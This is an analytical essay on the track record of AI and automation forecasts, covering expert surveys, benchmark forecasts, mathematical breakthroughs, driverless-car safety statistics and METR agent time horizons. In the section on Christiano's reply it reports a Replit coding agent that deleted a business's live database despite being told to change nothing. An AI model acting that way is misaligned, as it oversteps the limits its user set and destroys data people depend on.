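None of these dates is very solid, because the answers depend so much on how the question is asked. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents expected machines to take about 70 years longer to do every occupation than to do every task. In 2016 they also thought that machines would need between 80 and 124 years to do the job of an AI researcher, depending on where the respondents had studied. That contradicts their forecast that machines would do every task within 45 years.

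Equivalent questions also produced very different forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues averaged the two methods because they don't know which is more accurate. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year revision that got so much attention, but the revision is still informative because the questions stayed the same between rounds.

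Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, a panel raised its estimates of AI's impact, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Forecasts of test scores can show how confident the forecasters were, and therefore how badly the results surprised them, whereas a forecast date shows only when a forecaster thought the event would become more likely than not.

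MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a short final answer that a program can check. In 2021 the best model solved about 7% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had created the test, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score in each of the next four years. According to *AI's bewildering rate of change*, they expected 12.7% after one year and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high.

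In June 2022 a Google model scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected about that score in 2025, so progress they had expected to take four years took about one. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt writes that the result was in the far right tail of their distributions, meaning they had considered it extremely unlikely. One forecaster commented on *AI forecasting one year in* that Hypermind's software had limited how much uncertainty they could express, but he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

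Much of the improvement came from methods that the forecasters had not seen applied to MATH. Researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering. They also had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which removes many careless mistakes. Google had also trained its model on a large amount of scientific text. Someone extrapolating from the 2021 scores had no data on the combined effect of these changes.

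Steinhardt then made good forecasts of his own for mid-2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, close to the middle of what he expected. The lesson he drew from the first round evidently helped, although one good year can't show that the problem was solved.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks to humanity. Some were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, and others were experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. The participants also tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers.

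The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
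| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, who write full proofs for six problems over two days. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' median forecast had been 2030 and the superforecasters' 2035, which gives stretch factors of about 0.4 and 0.2. Their Brier scores on the question were 0.84 and 0.95. The superforecasters' score is nearly as bad as the one Musk would get if his latest forecast turns out to be wrong.

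All four surprises depended on how quickly language models would improve, so they shouldn't count as separate errors. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters did about as well as the experts, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Good forecasters often assume that things will change slowly unless there is strong evidence otherwise. This works well for wars and elections, but it probably hurt the superforecasters here.

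Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The forecasts were about right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where some respondents seem to have ignored the existing trend and reasoned from the test's difficulty instead. So people do not always underestimate AI, at least when they look one year ahead and have a trend to extend.

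### Mathematics in 2026

As late as mid-2024, AI had trouble with high-school mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A year later Epoch AI added a fourth and hardest tier to the benchmark, with problems that could take a specialist weeks. The best model solved about 5% of them at first. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier too easy to be useful.

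By then, models were solving problems that no human had solved. In August, OpenAI published ten such results from Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at its ordinary prices. On October 6, OpenAI published 372 more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. A computer had checked a complete proof for 42% of them, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14.

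Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under 40. Tim Santens, a specialist quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of one of them as "complete science fiction". Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

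A count over a fixed set of problems is more useful than a list of successes or a list of failures, since both lists are selective. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems that papers mention most often and found that 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

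An older study gives an idea of what one should have expected. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed the notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that they had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them were still open a century after someone proposed them. The chance that such a conjecture falls within six months is then

1 − 0.5^(0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.35%

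so among 100 of them, one would expect about a third of a solution. The actual number was roughly 90 times as high. The two lists contain different problems, but that can't explain much of the gap, since the half-life predicts about 21 solutions over the 34 years to 2025, which fits djbinder's figure of fewer than 32.

Counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, were a minority of the AI results in both counts, even though a machine can search through so many cases. They made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had achieved in the previous ten years.

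The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2023 already knew about ChatGPT and GPT-4 and had just brought their date for human-level AI forward by 13 years. They still expected it to take 27 years for a machine to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, but Alpöge worked on it with Claude, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided who should get the $1 million, because its rules were written before such a case could arise. OpenAI's October results fit the survey's wording better, since the company gave its model a long list of open problems and the model solved some of them. If they count, the wait was three years and the stretch factor is 0.11, the lowest for any forecast considered so far.

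### Capability without deployment

All of these successes concern when a capability arrived, while most of the late forecasts in earlier sections were about deployment or jobs. A sceptic could accept everything above and still expect decades to pass before machines take over much work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was deeply impressed by the October results, but wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them. He expects uses to follow once people, or machines, have absorbed the ideas, but that could take a long time.

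The objection doesn't make the forecasts right. Grace and colleagues told respondents in 2023 to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so it is right to score their answers by the date the capability arrived. The tournament questions were also about results. In both cases, knowledgeable people predicted when a machine would be able to do something, and their dates were years or decades too late.

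These forecasts were about capability, which limits what we can conclude by comparing them with General Motors' forecast, which proved too early but was about running a taxi service at scale. It is fairer to compare them with other forecasts of capability. Some of those were also too early, including Hinton's five years for reading scans and Simon's twenty for all human work. The survey and the tournament show that such forecasts can err in either direction, even when made by people who study AI for a living.

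The test scores deserve less weight than the proofs. No one is employed to answer MATH problems, and a model can do well on exam questions while failing at the less tidy work around them. A new proof is what research mathematicians produce, and others can use it as soon as they trust it, so new capabilities in mathematics can become useful unusually quickly. Failures also do unusually little harm. OpenAI's model produced nothing worth publishing on more than 90% of the problems it tried, but the company lost only computing time because it could discard the failures before anyone relied on them.

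## Why rare errors can delay deployment

A driverless taxi company has to make dangerous failures extremely rare before it sells rides, because passengers can't check the car's driving before relying on it, as mathematicians can with a proof. A system that is mostly right can take years to become that reliable. People now use the same reasoning to forecast when AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, will work without supervision.

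### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A machine that has never failed may simply have been lucky. If it fails with probability F on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, the 95% upper bound, is

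F = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred flawless trials therefore leave open a failure rate of up to 3%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

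The requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. After one death the upper bound becomes about 4.7 ÷ n, which raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and after two deaths it is nearly 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for basing their requirements of billions of miles on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which doesn't depend on that distribution.

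Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving alone before selling rides. Companies didn't wait for such proof. Waymo had carried paying passengers without a driver for more than five years before its cars reached 270 million driverless miles. Companies can also judge safety from less severe crashes. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the rate for deaths, so 4 million miles without an injury would show that a company's cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A car that rarely injures anyone probably rarely kills anyone, although the deadliest crashes may have unusual causes.

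The need for proof has therefore delayed driverless cars less than the 275-million-mile figure suggests. But safety gets harder to prove as machines improve, because a safer car has to drive further before anyone can tell how safe it is. Changing the software also weakens the evidence, since the earlier miles were driven with the old version.

### Why longer tasks need more reliable steps

The calculation for the 100-station production line also applies to any task that fails if one step fails. If each of k steps succeeds with probability p and the steps fail independently, the task succeeds with probability pᵏ.

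This makes short demonstrations misleading. A machine that gets through a five-step demonstration 95% of the time will finish a 100-step job only 36% of the time, because the job is like 20 demonstrations in a row. To finish 99% of 100-step jobs, it must get each step right 99.99% of the time. Engineers count success rates in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. A job ten times longer needs roughly one more nine at each step for the same overall success rate.

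The formula underestimates the chance of success if the machine can repair its mistakes. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, its success rate on a 100-step job with p at 99% rises from 37% to 90%. The formula overestimates the chance of success if one mistake leads to others. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which language models that answered without reasoning first were more likely to err after earlier errors. When the model Qwen3 reasoned first, it was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn.

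### Fixing failures that rarely repeat

Developers improve a machine by finding out why it failed and fixing the cause. How well this works depends on how many causes there are. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, calls unexpected dangerous situations "surprises". In his talks, he has compared two imaginary cars that each meet one surprise per million miles.

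| | Car with few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles of testing | Almost certainly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

Each car encounters about 1,000 surprises in its billion miles of testing. The first car encounters every kind of surprise about ten times, so its developers can fix them all. The second encounters almost 1,000 different kinds, and fixing all of them makes it only 1% safer. The second car faces a long tail, meaning many situations that are each rare but together common enough to cause most serious failures.

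The developers couldn't tell the two cars apart by their initial failure rates, but they could by checking whether the same kinds of failure recur. The share of past failures whose kind has occurred only once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. For the second car that share is about 99%, so most of its risk comes from kinds of failure that haven't occurred yet.

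Real cars probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose as many causes of failure occur once every 10 to 100 million miles as once every 1 to 10 million, and so on for each tenfold increase in rarity. If developers fix each cause the first time they see it, the remaining failure rate is inversely proportional to the total distance driven. Each 90% cut in the failure rate therefore requires ten times the total distance.

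A bigger fleet helps because it encounters rare situations sooner. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that its cars encounter every week or month what a driver might encounter once in a lifetime. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove 3.9 million miles a week. That is about five lifetimes of driving each week, if a person drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years. One fix can also cover situations that no car has encountered yet. For example, a neural network that learns to avoid an overturned lorry may also avoid an overturned caravan.

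Koopman warns that a developer who only test-drives a car and fixes the failures that turn up may never make it safe enough. He thinks the car must also recognise unfamiliar situations so that it can respond safely. Waymo's cars do this when they stop and ask a remote worker for help, though they sometimes block a junction.

### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates these lengths for a large set of tasks, mostly by timing people, and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve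 crosses 50%, and it has recently doubled about every four months.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

These are METR's original estimates, and both GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% horizon has kept rising since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's latest release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks.

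The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, if it hasn't already failed. This is a constant hazard, and it makes success decline like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample. With T as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

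2^(−t ÷ T)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 99% horizon is the value of t at which the expression equals 0.99, which is T × log₂(1 ÷ 0.99), or about T ÷ 69. Since 69 is about 2 to the power of 6.1, the 99% horizon is about 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon. The table assumes that horizons at every success rate double every four months.

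| Success rate | Horizon at that rate | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | T ÷ 3.1 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 90% | T ÷ 6.6 | 2.7 | 11 months |
| 99% | T ÷ 69 | 6.1 | 2 years |
| 99.9% | T ÷ 693 | 9.4 | 3 years 2 months |
| 99.99% | T ÷ 6,931 | 12.8 | 4 years 3 months |

For example, Opus 4.6 would complete 99% of tasks that take a person about ten minutes. An agent that completed 99% of 12-hour tasks would arrive about two years later. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another 13 months.

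### Where the half-life model fails

If the hazard were constant, every model's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. The ratios in METR's estimates are larger, and they grew from 3.9 to 10.7 during 2025. A constant hazard would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

Some of that gap came from METR's calculations. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of about 55 minutes at 50% reliability and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of only 2.8. If Opus 4.5's 50% horizon fell by 20% and its 80% horizon rose by a third, its ratio would still be more than 6.

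Ord has since given up the constant hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his new conclusion that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". It also reports curves that a researcher named Hamilton fitted with an extra number, κ, so that success on a task of length t becomes

2^(−(t ÷ T)^κ)

This is Ord's original model when κ is 1. When κ is below 1, the agent is most likely to fail early. Hamilton found κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

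A declining hazard makes the wait for reliable agents longer, because failures come early and even short tasks fail fairly often. The 99% horizon becomes T divided by 69^(1 ÷ κ), which is T ÷ 110 when κ is 0.9 and about T ÷ 1,160 when κ is 0.6. At four months per doubling, the wait is then between 27 and 41 months, compared with two years under a constant hazard.

However, the decline may be an illusion caused by mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. Its success rate drops quickly and then levels off, even though the hazard is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that results from a set of different tasks can't show whether the hazard falls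 within tasks or only differs between them.

METR's results suggest that a 50% success rate largely reflects a mix of tasks an agent reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. GPT-5's 50% horizon falls between 90 minutes and three hours. On tasks that take people that long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the agent can do would get much more reliable work from it than the 50% figure implies.

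*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard accelerates, the opposite of Ord's new finding, with performance collapsing in as few as 16 steps that the agent chose for itself. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because that study counts an agent's steps and METR counts human working time, but they do show that no single curve describes every kind of agent and task.

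The 99% horizon is also an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. By the 3 ÷ n rule, even a perfect score on METR's 228 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.3%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Opus 4.6's predicted 99% horizon of ten minutes lies inside that range, so a task's length would be a poor guide to whether the model can do it.

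Estimates at the long end are also uncertain because, as of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The pace of improvement is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

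### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led AI for Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, thinks many AI forecasters are making the same mistake as early forecasters of driverless cars. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he recalled riding in one of Google's cars around 2014. It drove perfectly around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close to ready. He now finds demonstrations unimpressive, because getting something to work 90% of the time is only the first nine. He said each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes the same amount of work as the one before.

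Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, which is 20 to 30 months per nine. He wasn't sure of the number, and nobody can check it with public data. But in both his rule and Ord's model, each nine takes a fixed time. In Ord's model, that time is about 13 months for agents at the recent pace.

If the long tail means that each nine of reliability takes ten times as much driving as the last, the work per nine can stay constant only if the fleet grows, the simulations improve, or each fix covers more situations. Tesla had all of these advantages to some degree, since its customers bought more cars every year and those cars could send back data. A developer without such a growing supply of experience could take longer to reach each successive nine.

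Karpathy said that software a company runs for its customers needs many nines of reliability, unlike, say, a program someone writes for fun, because one mistake could leak the social security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He called the possible harm from bad software "almost unbounded", whereas a car crash harms the people nearby.

Security flaws are also serious because attackers search for the rare inputs that break a program, whereas drivers meet rare situations only by chance. A flaw that would affect one user in a billion by accident can therefore cause harm as soon as an attacker finds it.

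### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano had already answered a version of this argument in July 2023, in the post about the bets he lost on driverless cars. He thought some people were relying too heavily on one example when they concluded from the delays that reliability would hold back AI everywhere. Driving is unusual even for people, because most of it is easy and being good at it mainly means not making a mistake at a rare dangerous moment. A software engineer, by contrast, can write tests, think again and correct the code before anyone uses it.

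Attempts at the same task are not independent, so retrying helps an agent less than it would if they were. If an agent succeeds on 46% of attempts and a test reliably recognises success, four independent attempts would produce at least one success 91% of the time (1 − 0.54⁴). Among tasks near its horizon, however, GPT-5 always failed on a third, so no number of attempts would raise its success rate much above 67%.

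The test must also be good. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that a model sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one when simply asked to reconsider. A failing test, by contrast, gives the model new information.

A person can do the checking instead. Let h be the time a person needs to do a task, c the time needed to check an agent's attempt, and s the agent's success rate. Someone who checks the attempt and redoes the task if it is wrong spends c + (1 − s)h on average. Delegating saves time when

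c < s × h

With a success rate of 46% on a three-hour task, the agent is worth using if checking its work takes less than about 1 hour 20 minutes. A driver can't save time this way, because checking a car that may fail at any moment means watching the road for the whole journey, which takes about as long as driving.

Christiano's argument is therefore strong on when agents will become useful but weaker on when they will be deployed, because deployment requires them to work without a person standing by. Work meets that requirement early if software can check the results, as it can for many proofs and programs. If a person has to check every result, the job has changed but isn't fully automated.

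Some actions can't wait for a check. A car crash can't be undone, and most of a car's mistakes can't be kept off the road, but software errors can sometimes be reversed and contained. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a business run by the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. The incident seems to support Karpathy, since hours of good work didn't make up for one bad command, but Lemkin recovered the data. Replit then separated the databases that its agents work on from the ones that customers use.

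Karpathy and Christiano partly agree. Karpathy accepts that many jobs don't require as much reliability as driving. Christiano thinks the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than test scores suggest, and he expects to see it throughout machine learning. They disagree about how much valuable work allows people to catch failures in time.

### How reliable agents were in 2026

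OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own researchers, gives the most detailed figures on agents doing real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
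| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures provide another test of the constant hazard, which predicts that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The October rate for the longer tasks should then have been about 21%, but it was 35%. The March rate should have been 5%, but it was 13%. Differences between tasks probably explain much of the gap. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs a finished model for its users, which is close to what Karpathy had in mind.

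Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. By his figures, OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, compared with 26.7 hours for the best models in September on METR's measure. The 26.7 hours is an estimate converted from scores on a different index, not a METR measurement. Naam's critics also object that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would make 80% success hard for anyone to reach. These objections could account for much of the gap, but the two figures differ by a factor of 133, so the errors would have to be very large to explain all of it.

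Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. Progress was fast at lower success rates. The length of task that agents could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled between March and October, since they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If both findings are right, agents' ability to complete longer tasks some of the time is improving much faster than their ability to complete short tasks reliably. METR would then be too optimistic about ordinary work in expecting horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

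OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily anyway. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on them, while the company still describes people as central to its research. We would expect both from Christiano's argument, because an expert can discard the agents' bad results and keep the good ones.

Agents do worse when nobody can check their work automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on tasks from her own organisation, Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In a similar test in METR's November release, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's staff judged them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. But they rated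 newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it for the best models a year earlier.

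## What the cases have in common and where they differ

If rare errors hold machines back, delays should be longer where errors are serious and nobody can catch them than where errors are minor or a person can step in. The cases in driving, translation, radiology and robotics differ enough to test this, but it helps to put the forecasts on one scale first.

### Eighteen forecasts on one scale

The table gives waits in years from the date of each forecast. A plus sign marks an open forecast, whose wait had not ended by December 5, 2026. The stretch factor is in brackets next to the date the forecaster meant. A dash marks a date that doesn't apply or that nobody has established, such as the year Waymo's cars first drove as safely as people.

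| Forecast | Promised wait | Capability | Deployment | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in several languages | 5 | 71 | 44 (8.8) | 72+ |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 20 | 66+ (3.3+) | 66+ | 66+ |
| Gou, 2011: a million robots at Foxconn | 3 | – | 15+ (5.1+) | Perhaps 5, at one factory |
| Google, 2012: ordinary people ride in driverless cars | 5 | – | 8.1 (1.6) | 14+ |
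| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | 2 | 11+ (5.5+) | 11+ | 11+ |
| Christiano, 2016: driverless taxis in ten cities | 7.2 | – | 9.8 (1.4) | 10+ |
| Ford, 2016: its own driverless taxi | 5.4 | 10+ | 10+ (1.9+) | 10+ |
| Hinton, 2016: AI beats radiologists, who lose their work | 5 | 10+ (2+) | 10+ | 10+ (2+) |
| AI researchers, 2016: robots fold laundry | 5.5 | 10+ (1.9+) | 10+ | 10+ |
| AI researchers, 2016: AI writes simple Python | 8 | At most 6.7 (0.8) | – | – |
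| AI researchers, 2016: AI matches the best Putnam students | 34 | 9.4 (0.3) | – | – |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale | 2.1 | – | 4.6 (2.2) | 9+ |
| Waymo, 2017: public driverless rides | 0.5 | – | 2.9 (about 6) | 9+ |
| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla taxis | 1.7 | – | 7.6+ (4.5+) | 7.6+ |
| Aurora, 2021: driverless freight | 2.5 | – | 3.8 (1.5) | 5+ |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021: AI solves half of MATH | 4 | 1 (0.3) | – | – |
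| Musk, 2021: Optimus on sale | 2.4 | 5.3+ | 5.3+ (2.2+) | 5.3+ |
| Tournament experts, 2022: AI wins Olympiad gold | 8 | 3 (0.4) | – | – |

Hinton's row uses his five-year deadline and his claim about scans in general. His ten-year deadline would halve both factors.

Ten of these forecasts have come true, with a median stretch factor of about 1.4. The other eight are open and overdue, and counting each at the stretch factor it has already reached raises the median to at least 1.9. The median for the ten alone understates the delays because the later an event comes, the longer its forecast is left out of the count.

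*Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, on the satirical website MuskOmeter, lists 94 predictions and gives an average delay of "2x" for those that are late. That average apparently covers only the 14 that came true after their deadlines. It leaves out another 46 that passed their deadlines and haven't come true. Some of the 46 may now be impossible, so not all of them are still open forecasts. Anyone who doubles Musk's dates is assuming that everything he promises eventually happens.

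Forecasts that aren't yet due create the opposite bias. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the best Putnam students in 2050 and to work as a surgeon in 2053. We can score the Putnam forecast now because it came true early, but we can't give the surgery forecast a final score before 2053 unless it does too. So every forecast with a distant date that we can score today was too slow, which partly explains the low factors in the table.

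### Does an expensive error mean a long delay?

A late forecast doesn't by itself support the reliability explanation, since the machine may simply not have worked. The explanation is about the gap between the capability date and the deployment date. Let q be the chance that a machine fails at a task, L the cost of a failure, and S the saving from not paying a person. Removing the person is worthwhile when

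q × L < S

Suppose a driverless ride saves $10 and a crash with a serious injury costs $1 million. The service saves money overall only if such crashes happen in fewer than one in 100,000 rides. If a laundry robot saves 20 cents a shirt and refolding a bad one costs 40 cents, it can fail almost half the time and still save money. Catching errors early lowers the cost of each one, so it also lowers the reliability a machine needs.

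Translation fits this well because an error does much more harm in some texts than in others. People used rough translations of web pages 28 years before machines matched professionals, but hospitals and courts still want a human check. The same sorting occurs in China, where translation companies deliver nearly 30% of jobs with no human work and about 40% after a human edit. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗* (樊, 2026) reports these figures from a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Peng added that no reputable publisher would print raw machine output.

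Content moderation also fits this pattern. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Wrongly removing a holiday photo usually does little harm, and the platform can restore it.

In driving, the best comparison is between Tesla's two services. Tesla sells supervised software to people who sit ready to take over. Ehsan reports that this software has approval in nine EU countries, with more than 100,000 customers. Tesla's cars carry passengers unsupervised in only eight cities. Both services use much the same technology, so the main difference is whether a person in the car can catch an error.

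Starship's small delivery robots, which carry groceries along pavements, had made 100,000 deliveries by August 2019, more than a year before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. A reader of Paul Christiano's 2023 post pointed out that he had ignored them. A slow, light robot can't do much damage, so the reliability explanation predicts that such robots would come into use before driverless cars. But driving slowly on a pavement is also easier than driving a car, so the comparison can't show whether the lower risk or the easier task made the difference.

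The explanation doesn't hold for laundry. A badly folded shirt costs almost nothing and anyone can see it, so on the figures above a laundry robot could be about 50,000 times less reliable than a driverless taxi and still be acceptable. Yet people can hail a driverless taxi in 15 American cities, while robots still don't fold as fast as a shop assistant. Robots have been delayed longest in the work where their errors cost least, because for most of the period they couldn't do that work at a useful speed.

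Radiology is harder to classify. Errors can be fatal, and apparently no screening programme has let software send out results alone, even though it probably matched radiologists on screening mammograms about seven years ago. This fits the pattern of serious errors delaying unsupervised use, but the history of mammogram software in the United States shows that hospitals will also adopt unreliable software if somebody pays them to.

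American regulators approved such software in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with it. Mousa writes that by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies but did not detect more cancer. Medicare did not stop the extra payment until 2018.

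A doctor's presence made the software acceptable to use, but it didn't make the software's errors harmless. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. Many seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The doctor remained responsible for the result even when she was bad at noticing the software's mistakes, and hospitals may have needed her to take responsibility more than they needed her to check the software.

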